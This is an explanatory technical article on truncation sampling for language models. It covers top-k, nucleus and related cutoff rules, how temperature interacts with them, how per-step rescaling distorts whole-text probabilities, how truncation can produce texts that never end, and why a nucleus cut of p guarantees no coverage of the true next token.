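# Top-k and nucleus sampling: what truncation does to a language model's output and why it guarantees no coverage

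## How top-k and nucleus sampling pick the next token

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Top-k sampling and nucleus sampling both discard the less probable tokens and pick at random among the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a fixed share of the total. Researchers at Facebook proposed top-k sampling in 2018, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI proposed nucleus sampling a year later. Both remain in wide use. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the common ways to stabilise generation.

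Truncation may discard the word a person would have written at a given point in the text, and then no number of repeated draws at that point will produce it.

### From scores to a next-token distribution

The units in question are tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can read and write, runs to tens of thousands of entries. For a given context (the text so far), the network inside the model computes one real number per token, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

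P(x) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y))

Here u(x) is the logit of token x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-token vocabulary after the words "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

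The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, including tokens that would make no sense in the context. Training also encourages this. At each position of a training text, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that this penalty goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. Giving every token a little probability limits the penalty when an unlikely token comes next.

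The software divides every logit by the temperature, T, before it applies the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. In the textbook's example, T = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59 and T = 0.1 raises it to .95, while T = 10 puts all four tokens between .23 and .27. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens or reduces a probability to zero.

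Picking a token from the distribution is a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same context always leads to the same text. Jurafsky and Martin describe this text as generic and often quite repetitive. Plain sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 draws out of 100 and "that" in about 8. Either way, the software adds the chosen token to the context and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. A bad choice therefore affects every later prediction, because it stays in the context.

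### The problem the rules answered

In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained networks to write stories from prompts, using about 300,000 stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts. Beam search, a common decoding method at the time, extends several partial texts in parallel and looks for the one with the highest total probability. It produced common phrases, text repeated from the training set, and short, generic sentences. Sampling from the full vocabulary of 104,960 entries could instead pick a very unlikely word, a kind of mistake absent from the training data. To avoid both problems, they sampled each word from only the 10 most probable.

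Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed both failures in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by giving OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the opening of a mock news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor who quoted the cattle talking about lunch.

They traced the loops to a feedback effect: the probability of a phrase rose each time the phrase recurred, so a search for probable text kept repeating it. They traced the nonsense to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens whose tiny probabilities add up. If the tail holds 2 per cent of the probability at every step, a passage of 200 tokens contains four draws from the tail on average, and the chance that it contains none is below 2 per cent. Cutting off the tail prevents those draws, and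 both groups found that it gave better text.

### Sort, cut, rescale, draw

At every position in the text, the two rules go through the same four steps and differ only at the second.

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most probable token to the least.
2. Cut the list. Top-k sampling keeps the first k tokens. Nucleus sampling goes down the list adding up probabilities, and stops at the token that brings the total to p or more.
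3. Rescale. Every token below the cut gets probability zero. Divide the probability of each remaining token by the sum of the remaining probabilities, so that they again add up to one.
4. Draw one token at random from the rescaled distribution.

The tokens that survive step 2 are the truncation set. The sum in step 3 is the retained mass Z, the total probability the model assigns to that set. Each token x in the set ends up with probability P(x)/Z. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) writes both cuts as optimisation problems. Top-k sampling finds the most probable set of a given size, and nucleus sampling finds the smallest set with at least a given total probability.

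After "She opened the", an invented model with an eight-token vocabulary gives a fairly flat distribution, which the two rules change as follows.

| Token | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | .32 | .485 | .352 |
| window | .20 | .303 | .220 |
| book | .14 | .212 | .154 |
| letter | .10 | 0 | .110 |
| box | .08 | 0 | .088 |
| gate | .07 | 0 | .077 |
| drawer | .05 | 0 | 0 |
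| umbrella | .04 | 0 | 0 |
| Retained mass Z | 1 | .66 | .91 |

With k = 3, the truncation set is "door", "window" and "book". Their total probability is .66, so the probability of "door" rises to .32/.66 = .485. With p = .9, the first five tokens total only .84, so the nucleus also includes "gate", which brings the total to .91. Because the nucleus always includes the token that brings the total to p or above, its retained mass is never less than p and is usually a little more.

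In a peaked distribution, one token has most of the probability. For example, after "The capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" .93, "located" .03, "the" .02, "a" .01, and four other tokens a combined .01. "Paris" exceeds .9, so the nucleus contains only that token, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. Nucleus sampling is therefore the same as greedy decoding at this position. Top-k sampling with k = 3 keeps "Paris", "located" and "the", which have a combined probability of .98, and rescales their probabilities to .949, .031 and .020.

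Holtzman and colleagues based their case for nucleus sampling on this contrast, because no single k suits both kinds of context. A small k removes reasonable words where the distribution is flat (a third of the probability, in the first example), which makes the text bland. If k is large, unsuitable tokens get in where the distribution is peaked, and rescaling makes them more likely than they were under the model. The size of the nucleus changes with the context, usually between one and a thousand tokens by their account, but it can be much larger. Hewitt and colleagues report that top-p sampling with GPT-2 allows more than ten thousand tokens after the single word "The".

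Nucleus sampling also has a weakness where the distribution is peaked. GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of .96 after "My name", and its Large version gives "Trump" .96 after "Donald". With p = .95, each nucleus contains only that one word, so the model can't write "My name was", even though it is good English. Hewitt and colleagues object that a token with a probability of nearly 1 − p can be excluded merely because another token already has a probability of at least p. In a vocabulary of 50,000, where an equal share would be .00002, a token with a probability of .04 is a strong candidate.

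Temperature is usually applied before truncation, and it affects the two rules differently. It doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same set at every temperature and only the probabilities within that set change. The nucleus, however, can gain or lose tokens. At T = 2, the probability of "Paris" in the example falls from .93 to .61, and the p = .9 nucleus grows from one token to five. The tokens that nucleus sampling keeps therefore depend on the temperature as well as on p.

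Definitions of top-k sampling differ in how they handle ties. In the peaked example, the four least probable tokens have probability .0025 each. Li and colleagues' definition puts the whole vocabulary in some order and keeps exactly k tokens, so k = 5 keeps one of these four. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) give every tied token the rank of the last one in its group, so all four rank eighth and k = 5 keeps only the four more probable tokens. A reader of the generated text would hardly notice the difference, but it can affect counts of how often a rule excludes a given token.

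### Four other cuts

Other rules sort, rescale and draw in much the same way but choose the cutoff differently. Two of them use the entropy of the next-token distribution, h = −Σ P(x) log P(x), with natural logarithms. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and exp(h) is the number of equally probable tokens that would have the same entropy. The distribution after "She opened the" has an entropy of 1.86, equivalent to about 6.4 equally probable tokens, and the one after "The capital of France is" has an entropy of 0.36, equivalent to about 1.4.

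| Rule | Setting | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p sampling | b, usually .05 to .1 | those with P(x) at least b times the probability of the top token |
| Epsilon-sampling | ε, for example .0003 or .0009 | those with P(x) > ε |
| Eta-sampling | ε, around .0009 | those with P(x) > η, where η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−h)) |
| Locally typical sampling | τ, for example .2 or .95 | those whose −log P(x) is nearest to h, added in order of nearness until their probabilities sum to at least τ |

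*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduces min-p sampling, which is designed for high temperatures. Its threshold is the top token's probability multiplied by a constant b. With b = .1, the threshold is .032 after "She opened the", where all eight tokens pass, and .093 after "The capital of France is", where only "Paris" does. In one of the paper's real examples, the model has to continue a definition of a rainbow after the words "dispersion of". It gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent at temperature 1, but only 34.4 per cent at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p sampling still admits "water", "sunshine" and "moisture", whereas min-p sampling keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

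Epsilon-sampling and eta-sampling both come from Hewitt and colleagues. Epsilon-sampling sets one fixed floor under every token's probability. With a floor of .0003 it readmits the good words that the nucleus drops after "My name". Its trouble lies at the flat end. If 10,000 tokens were equally probable, each would have .0001, and a floor of .0009 would reject every one of them. (Li and colleagues' version then falls back on the most probable token.)

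Eta-sampling lowers the floor where the distribution is spread out. The table gives the formula from Hewitt and colleagues' paper. In its general form the second term is α · exp(−h), with α between 0 and 1, and they set α to √ε so that users choose only one number. With ε = .0009, √ε is .03, and for the 10,000 equally likely tokens the floor falls to .03 × .0001 = .000003, which all of them pass. The second term sets the floor only when exp(−h) is below √ε, which here means a distribution at least as spread out as about 33 equally likely tokens. For more concentrated distributions, including both eight-token examples, eta-sampling and epsilon-sampling with the same ε keep the same tokens.

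Locally typical sampling is based on an argument by Meister and colleagues that speakers avoid words carrying far more or far less information than expected in context. The information content of a token is −log P(x), and its expected value is the entropy. After "She opened the", the expected value is 1.86. "Book" is nearest at 1.97, followed by "window" at 1.61, while "door" is further off at 1.14 because it is so predictable. With τ = .2, one of the settings they tested, the truncation set is "book" and "window". This excludes "door", the most probable token, which no other rule described here can do. With τ = .9, the set is the same six tokens as the nucleus, and after "The capital of France is" it is again "Paris" alone.

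### The true token and coverage

The probabilities so far are the model's own. They are only estimates of the true distribution, from which the next token of real text comes. The true token is the one that actually comes next in a particular text. If a novelist wrote "She opened the umbrella", the true token is "umbrella", and both the top-3 set and the p = .9 nucleus leave it out. If the novelist had written "letter" instead, the nucleus would include the true token but the top-3 set would not.

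Coverage is the probability that the true token lies in the truncation set. It is the sum of the true probabilities of the tokens in the set, whereas the retained mass is the sum of the model's probabilities for the same tokens. The two sums agree if the model's probabilities are right, but none of the four steps checks whether they are. Li and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean how much of the truncated distribution over whole texts a collection of generated texts accounts for.

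Garcés Arias and colleagues measure the exclusion rate, which is the share of positions in a human text where the writer's token falls outside the model's truncation set. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the true distribution or having a theory of how the writer chose the words.

A truncation set that excludes the writer's token may still contain good continuations, because that token is rarely the only acceptable one. Garcés Arias and colleagues define, for each position, the set of tokens the writer would have accepted, and treat the written token as the only observed member of that set. The novelist with the umbrella might have accepted "parasol" or "door", so text drawn from a set without "umbrella" may still read well. Top-k sampling can exclude acceptable tokens even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. If a position has twelve acceptable tokens, k = 10 excludes at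 least two of them.

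## What the cut does to the model's distribution

The retained mass Z measures how far truncation moves the sampler from the model at a single position, and these changes multiply over a whole text. A sampler that stays close to the model at every step can still favour texts that are unlikely under the model, and it can generate texts that never end.

### One position

If S is the truncation set and Z is its total probability under the model's distribution P, the sampler's distribution Q gives each token x in S probability P(x)/Z and every other token zero. Truncation multiplies every kept token's probability by the same factor, 1/Z, so the ratio between any two kept tokens doesn't change. After "She opened the", "door" is 1.6 times as likely as "window" under the model (.32 against .20), in the top-3 set (.485 against .303) and in the p = .9 nucleus (.352 against .220). Q is P conditioned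 on the next token being in S. Drawing from P, and redrawing whenever the token is outside S, would produce the same distribution.

Two standard measures give the size of the change. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences, token by token. The discarded tokens lose 1 − Z between them and the kept tokens gain 1 − Z between them, so half the sum is

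TV(Q, P) = 1 − Z.

With k = 3 after "She opened the", the distance is .34. The sampler and the untruncated model can therefore be made to pick the same token at most 66 times in 100, however their random choices are coordinated.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over tokens drawn from Q. That ratio is 1/Z for every kept token, so the average is simply

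KL(Q‖P) = −ln Z.

The divergence in the other direction, KL(P‖Q), averages over tokens drawn from the model, which gives some probability to tokens that Q sets to zero. For those tokens the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is infinite, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever the cut removes a token. This affects evaluation, because researchers usually score a model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to human text. A truncated sampler gives probability zero to any text that contains an excluded token, so its score on most long human texts is minus infinity.

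The table gives the finite measures for the two example contexts.

| Context and rule | Z | Factor 1/Z | Total variation | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She opened the", k = 3 | .66 | 1.52 | .34 | .416 |
| "She opened the", p = .9 | .91 | 1.10 | .09 | .094 |
| "The capital of France is", k = 3 | .98 | 1.02 | .02 | .020 |
| "The capital of France is", p = .9 | .93 | 1.08 | .07 | .073 |

Under top-k sampling, Z depends entirely on the context. Its minimum is k divided by the vocabulary size, reached when every token is equally probable. For k = 50 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, that is about .001. Under nucleus sampling, Z can't fall below p, so the total variation distance is at most 1 − p and KL(Q‖P) is at most −ln p, which is .105 for p = .9. Nucleus sampling limits the distance from the model by letting the number of tokens kept, which top-k sampling fixes, vary with the context.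 In a peaked context such as the one about France, though, nucleus sampling can change the distribution more than top-k sampling does.

### Top-k as the solution to an optimisation problem

Fan and colleagues introduced top-k sampling as a practical remedy, without a theory behind it. It does solve a well-defined problem, though. Suppose a sampler may give probability to only k tokens and should stay as close as possible to the model, as measured by KL(R‖P) for a candidate distribution R. If R puts all its probability on a set S with mass Z under the model, then

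KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) − ln Z,

where Q is again the model's distribution cut to S and rescaled. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For a given S, then, the best choice is R = Q, at a cost of −ln Z. The cost is lowest when Z is highest, and no k tokens have a higher Z than the k most probable ones. The closest k-token distribution to the model is the rescaled top-k distribution.

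The same identity applies to nucleus sampling. A set S supports some distribution within a KL divergence of −ln p from the model exactly when Z, the model's total probability on S, is at least p. The nucleus is the smallest such set.

Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, generalise this result by letting k vary and adding a penalty λ for every token kept. With the KL divergence, the total to minimise is −ln Z + λk, so adding a token lowers it only if ln Z rises by more than λ. Take λ = .2. After "She opened the", Z goes from .32 to .52 to .66 to .76 as the set grows, and ln Z rises by .49, .24 and .14. The fourth token raises ln Z by less than λ, so the best k is 3. After "The capital of France is", the second token raises ln Z by only .03, so the best k is 1. Noarov and colleagues prove that the total is convex in k, which here means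 that each further token raises ln Z by less than the one before. A binary search can therefore find the best k in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

They also replace the KL divergence with other Bregman divergences, a class of difference measures that includes the squared error. Under mild conditions, the best tokens to keep are always the most probable ones, but the best way to redistribute the removed tokens' probability depends on the measure. The table shows four ways to redistribute it after "She opened the" with k = 3.

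| How the sampler shares out the lost .34 | door | window | book | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion, by dividing by Z (KL divergence) | .485 | .303 | .212 | .416 |
| In equal parts (squared error) | .433 | .313 | .253 | .422 |
| All to the most probable token (one limit of the family) | .660 | .200 | .140 | .478 |
| To the least probable tokens first, levelling them up (the opposite limit) | .333 | .333 | .333 | .473 |

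All four have the same total variation distance from the model, .34, because none of them lowers a kept token's probability. Total variation therefore gives a reason to keep the top k tokens, but only the KL divergence gives a reason to divide by Z.

The choice of rule can matter at high temperature. Noarov and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They compared the equal-parts rule, with k chosen separately at each position, against ordinary top-k sampling, with k fixed at the average of those values. At temperature 1 the two were about level, with 77.3 per cent correct for the equal-parts rule and 78.5 per cent for top-k. At temperature 1.5 the equal-parts rule scored 65.0 per cent and top-k 58.5 per cent. They aimed to show that the new rules can compete with top-k sampling, and did not compare them with nucleus or min-p sampling.

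Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, start from the logits instead of the model's probabilities. Their sampler chooses the distribution q that maximises

Σ q(x)u(x) − λΩ(q),

where the first term is the average logit of the tokens it would draw and Ω is a penalty. With λ = 0, all the probability goes to the top token, which is greedy decoding. If the penalty is the negative entropy, Σ q(x) ln q(x), the solution is the softmax with λ as the temperature. This penalty never produces a zero. Its slope, 1 + ln q(x), goes to minus infinity as q(x) approaches zero, so moving a little probability onto an unused token always improves the total. Ji and colleagues therefore obtain top-k and nucleus sampling by adding a separate rule that q must be zero outside the chosen set. In their account, the optimisation explains the rescaling, but the set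 itself comes from outside.

A quadratic penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities, produces zeros by itself. The solution, called sparsemax, gives token x probability (u(x) − η)/λ if its logit u(x) is above a threshold η, and zero otherwise. The threshold is set so that the probabilities sum to one. For three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0 and λ = 2, sparsemax gives .75, .25 and 0, while the softmax at the same λ gives .55, .33 and .12.

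These results all compare the sampler with the model or its logits, and none of the objectives includes the true distribution. Without a penalty for keeping tokens, the best approximation to the model is the model itself, as Noarov and colleagues note. The case for truncation therefore depends on the penalty λ and on the belief behind it, that real next-token distributions contain few plausible tokens and the model's small probabilities are mostly noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) also treats truncation as a correction for errors in the tail. The proofs show that top-k sampling is a good way to act on that belief, but they do not test whether it is true.

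### Temperature before the cut or after it

A sampler that uses both temperature and truncation can apply them in either order. The order doesn't matter for top-k sampling, which keeps the same k tokens at every temperature and gives them final probabilities proportional to exp(u(x)/T) either way.

For nucleus sampling the order does matter, because the cut depends on the probabilities. If temperature comes first, the sampler adds up the sharpened or flattened probabilities until they reach p. If the cut comes first, it adds up the model's original probabilities, and temperature only redistributes probability within that fixed set. The table shows the p = .9 nucleus after "She opened the" in both orders, where Z is the mass of the set under the model at temperature 1.

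| Temperature | Tokens kept, temperature first | Z | Tokens kept, cut first | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | .76 | 6 | .91 |
| 1 | 6 | .91 | 6 | .91 |
| 2 | 7 | .96 | 6 | .91 |

The floor on Z applies to the distribution that the sampler cuts. A nucleus always holds at least p of that distribution, but if a low temperature has already sharpened it, the nucleus can hold much less than p of the model's own distribution. In the first row, where T = 0.5 and p = .9, the sampler keeps only .76 of the model's probability and drops "box" and "gate", which it would keep if it made the cut before applying the temperature.

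High temperatures have the opposite effect, which can be very large with a real vocabulary. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that each rule kept when temperature was applied first. At one point in a science-fiction story by Llama 3.1 8B, with the same context at both temperatures, the p = .9 nucleus held 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2, out of about 128,000 in the vocabulary. In long texts by ten models, its median size rose from 2 tokens to about 90,000. This second comparison also includes the effect of different contexts, because each count comes from text that the sampler itself had written, and once a sampler has produced garbled text at temperature 2, the distributions that follow are likely to be flatter.

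The number of tokens kept by min-p sampling grew much more slowly, from a median of 1 to 14, because its threshold falls with the probability of the top token. Top-k sampling with k = 50 kept about 50 tokens at both temperatures, but a high temperature makes the poor tokens among them more likely.

Two newer rules keep the same tokens at any temperature. Top-nσ sampling, which Roush and colleagues favour, keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Dividing every logit by the temperature T scales the gaps and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the same tokens pass. The rule in *Min-k Sampling* (2026) sorts the logits and finds the steepest drop between neighbours, after dividing each drop by the full range of the logits and by the rank at which it occurs. Temperature cancels out of that ratio too.

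At ordinary temperatures, the order of temperature scaling and truncation seems to matter little for accuracy. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran top-p and min-p in both orders on maths and multiple-choice questions. Reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0 the two orders are the same procedure, so any difference there is due to chance, and some of the difference at 0.7 probably is too. Most software applies temperature first, but llama.cpp cuts first by default, so the same p and T can keep different sets of tokens in different programs.

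### Whole texts

Li and colleagues picture truncated sampling as a walk down a pruned tree. Each fork is a position in the text, each branch is a kept token and each leaf is a finished text. The sampler rescales at every fork. If a text has n tokens, its probability under the sampler is therefore its probability under the model divided by n separate values of Z:

Q(text) = P(text) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

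One could instead prune the tree and rescale only once, over all the surviving leaves. This gives the model's distribution conditioned on the text containing only allowed tokens. It divides every surviving text's probability by the same constant C, the total probability the model gives to all surviving texts, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. Rescaling at every fork preserves the ratios between the surviving tokens at that fork but not between whole texts, because the product of the Z values differs from text to text.

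Two-token texts with k = 2 show how large the difference can be. Suppose the model gives the first token A a probability of .5, B .4 and C .1. After A, ten tokens are equally likely. After B, three tokens have probabilities .90, .08 and .02. The sampler keeps A and B for the first token (Z = .9), two of the ten tokens after A (Z = .2), and the two most likely tokens after B (Z = .98).

| Surviving text | Model | Product of Z values | Sampler | Model conditioned on surviving texts |
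|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then one kept token | .05 | .18 | .278 | .102 |
| A, then the other kept token | .05 | .18 | .278 | .102 |
| B, then its likeliest token | .36 | .882 | .408 | .732 |
| B, then its second token | .032 | .882 | .036 | .065 |

The surviving texts have a total probability of C = .492 under the model. The model opens with A 50 per cent of the time, the sampler 56 per cent, and the conditioned model 20 per cent. The sampler stays close to the model's choice of opening, but it assigns all the probability of opening with A to the two surviving texts that begin that way. Each becomes more than five times as probable as it was under the model, while the probability of the most likely text after B barely changes. Conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of the surviving texts, but it makes A a much less common opening because the cut removed most of what follows A.

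The sampler writes a text C/(Z₁ × … × Zₙ) times as often as the conditioned model does, and C is also the average of Z₁ × … × Zₙ over the sampler's texts. The sampler therefore overproduces texts whose product is below average. These texts pass through flat distributions, where the cut removes a lot of probability. If every text had the same product, the sampler and the conditioned model would have identical distributions. This happens in the example with nucleus sampling at p = .9. The nucleus keeps A and B, nine of the ten tokens after A, and only the likeliest token after B. Z is exactly .9 at every fork, and the sampler and the conditioned model both open with A 56 per cent of the time. In real text the nucleus usually overshoots p by varying amounts, so some difference remains.

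Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this difference formally in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*. In one of their examples, also with k = 2, the rescaling reverses the order of two texts, so the one with the higher probability under the model becomes the less likely to be sampled. They prove that for some models the KL divergence between the sampler and the conditioned model grows in proportion to the length of the text. They also prove that for every model this divergence is at most the maximum length multiplied by −ln of the smallest Z that the rule allows. This bound is .105 per token for nucleus sampling with p = .9, and 6.9 per token for top-k sampling with k = 50 and their vocabulary of 50,432 tokens. These are worst cases, and the top-k bound assumes a completely flat distribution at every position, but the gap between them suggests why top-k sampling can distort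 texts more.

Conditioning gave worse text than rescaling at every step in their experiments, though it sounds more faithful to the model. The researchers could not sample from the conditioned model directly, so they approximated it by drawing a series of 500 texts with ordinary truncated sampling and keeping one at a time. A new text replaced the current one if its product of Z values was higher. Otherwise, it replaced the current one with probability equal to the new product divided by the current one. They compared the results with human text using MAUVE, which scores how similar two collections of texts are, with higher scores meaning more similar. For the largest model, Pythia 2.8B, nucleus sampling with p = .9 scored .507 with rescaling at every step and .110 with conditioning. Top-k sampling with k = 50 scored .288 and .038, respectively.

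Gareev and colleagues explain this partly by repetition. Once a text falls into a loop, the next token is highly predictable, so Z is close to 1 at every step and the product stays high. Conditioning therefore favours loops, whereas rescaling at every step raises the probability of less predictable texts relative to them. Conditioning also favours short texts, because a longer text has more chances to pass through a position where Z is low. The evidence is limited because the models were small, the scores were automatic, and the samples from the conditioned model were approximate, although the scores changed little after about 100 draws.

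Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, treat the distortion as a defect rather than a benefit, and find that it is large for top-k sampling and smaller for nucleus sampling. The two positions differ partly because they involve different comparisons. Conditioned text can be worse than ordinary truncated text even if, among ordinary samplers, those with less distortion do better. The distortion can also help detect machine-written text. *TempTest* looks for traces of step-by-step rescaling and can be used without knowing which model wrote the text.

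Importance sampling can in principle correct the distortion. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes this standard remedy for programs that force a model's output into a fixed format, which also rescale at every step. The method draws many texts and weights each one by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampler. For a truncated sampler, that weight is the product of the text's Z values. In the two-step example, the texts that open with A have weight .18 and those that open with B have weight .882, and applying these weights to the sampler's 56 to 44 split gives the conditioned model's 20 to 80. However, weighting cannot restore a text that the sampler never draws. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) similarly warns that when several models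 are combined, applying top-k or nucleus truncation to the combined distribution generally removes texts that the correction needs.

### Texts that never end

A language model ends a text by producing a special end token, which truncation can discard like any other token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, call a model consistent if the probability that it writes an endless text is zero. (Aboulalaâ uses the word "tight" for the same property.) They prove that there is a consistent model that never ends a text after truncation. The theorem covers any rule that discards at least one token at every step, including greedy decoding and top-k sampling with any k below the full vocabulary. It also applies to nucleus sampling whenever the least probable token has a probability below 1 − p.

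Consider a toy model whose vocabulary is ten words and an end token. At every position, each word has probability .095 and the end token has probability .05. The untruncated model stops after 20 tokens on average, and the chance that it is still writing after 200 is about 1 in 28,000. Top-k sampling with any k up to 10 excludes the end token, which ranks last. Nucleus sampling with p = .9 also excludes it, because nine words total only .855 and the tenth brings the sum to .95. With either method, the sampler never stops. Under nucleus sampling, its total variation distance from the model is only .05 at each position, but every text it writes is infinite, and the model gives any infinite text probability zero.

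In their proof, Welleck and colleagues build a network that behaves this way while still taking the whole preceding text into account. They first show that a model is consistent if the values inside the network stay within fixed bounds. The end token's logit then can't fall too far below the others, so its probability always exceeds some fixed ξ > 0. The probability that the text is still going after t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. They then choose the network's weights so that every ordinary token always has a positive logit and the end token always has a negative one. The end token therefore always ranks last, even though its probability stays above ξ, and any cut that removes at least one token removes it.

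Their remedy is to keep the end token in the truncation set at every step, whatever its rank. Rescaling divides by Z, which is at most 1, so the end token's probability never falls below what the model gave it. The bound (1 − ξ)^t therefore still holds, which guarantees that texts end. In the toy model, adding the end token back to the nucleus restores the full vocabulary and the average length of 20 tokens. But the remedy can make texts too short. With k = 5, the set becomes five words and the end token, with Z = .525, which raises the end token's probability from .05 to .095 and reduces the average length to 10.5 tokens.

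The theorem shows only that such models exist, so Welleck and colleagues also measured how often trained models fail to stop. They trained two kinds of small recurrent network on Wikipedia text, a simple tanh network and an LSTM, which retains information about earlier words better. Each network then continued passages from their first ten tokens. The researchers counted a text as non-terminating if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. The table gives the percentage of non-terminating texts, averaged over ten training runs.

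| Decoding rule | tanh network | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greedy decoding | 12.35 | 1.53 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nucleus, p = .2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Nucleus, p = .4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Nucleus, p = .2, end token always kept | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Nucleus, p = .4, end token always kept | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With random sampling the failure was very rare, even though these sets are far smaller than people normally use, and it became rarer as k or p grew. The highest nucleus rate was .13 per cent, and it varied between training runs by more than that. A few failures remained even when the end token was always kept. Welleck and colleagues attribute them to the 1,500-token limit, which a text can reach even if it would have stopped later, so they do not contradict the proof.

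Welleck and colleagues also proposed a model whose end-token probability rises at every step until it outranks everything else, so that even greedy decoding must stop. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) relaxes the requirement that this probability can only rise. Welleck and colleagues tested their version on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, after further training on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, 37.91 per cent of the standard model's continuations failed to stop within 500 tokens, and none of the modified model's did. The modified model predicted text less well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 27.25, compared with 20.92 for the standard model. Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with k = 1, but these results are probably a poor guide to how often GPT-2 would run on under nucleus sampling or top-k sampling with a larger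 k, because greedy decoding failed to stop at least ten times as often as any random sampler in the recurrent networks.

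## Why a 90 per cent cut does not mean 90 per cent coverage

Nucleus sampling with p = .9 guarantees a retained mass of at least .9, but no minimum coverage. If P is the model's distribution, P* the true one and S the truncation set, the retained mass is Z = P(S) and the coverage is P*(S).

The table repeats the model's probabilities after "She opened the" and puts an invented true distribution beside them.

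| Token | Model, P | Invented truth, P* |
|---|---|---|
| door | .32 | .25 |
| window | .20 | .15 |
| book | .14 | .12 |
| letter | .10 | .12 |
| box | .08 | .08 |
| gate | .07 | .04 |
| drawer | .05 | .10 |
| umbrella | .04 | .14 |
| Sum over the p = .9 nucleus (first six) | .91 | .76 |
| Sum over the top three | .66 | .52 |

Under this true distribution, 24 writers in 100 would continue with "drawer" or "umbrella", and the nucleus sampler can produce neither.

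### No bound from the model's probabilities alone

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) describes an ideal version of the rule, in which an oracle knows the true probability of every possible answer. The oracle sorts the answers from most to least probable and keeps the fewest whose probabilities add up to at least .9. No smaller fixed set contains the right answer with probability at least .9. Nucleus sampling follows the same procedure but uses the model's estimates instead of the true probabilities. Romano and colleagues note that this substitution removes any statistical guarantee, because the estimates may be poor.

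Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021), in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, make the same point about forecasts of whether people on probation will be arrested again. They call the set built from estimated probabilities "naive". It has the stated coverage if the estimates equal the true probabilities, but nobody knows how accurate the estimates are. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, apply this to language models, stating that top-k and nucleus sampling provide no coverage guarantees.

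Suppose a rule computes the truncation set from the model's distribution P alone, and for some P it drops a token x. If the true distribution gives x a probability of 1, the rule still drops x, because its input has not changed, and the coverage is zero. Therefore, no positive lower bound on coverage can hold for every true distribution.

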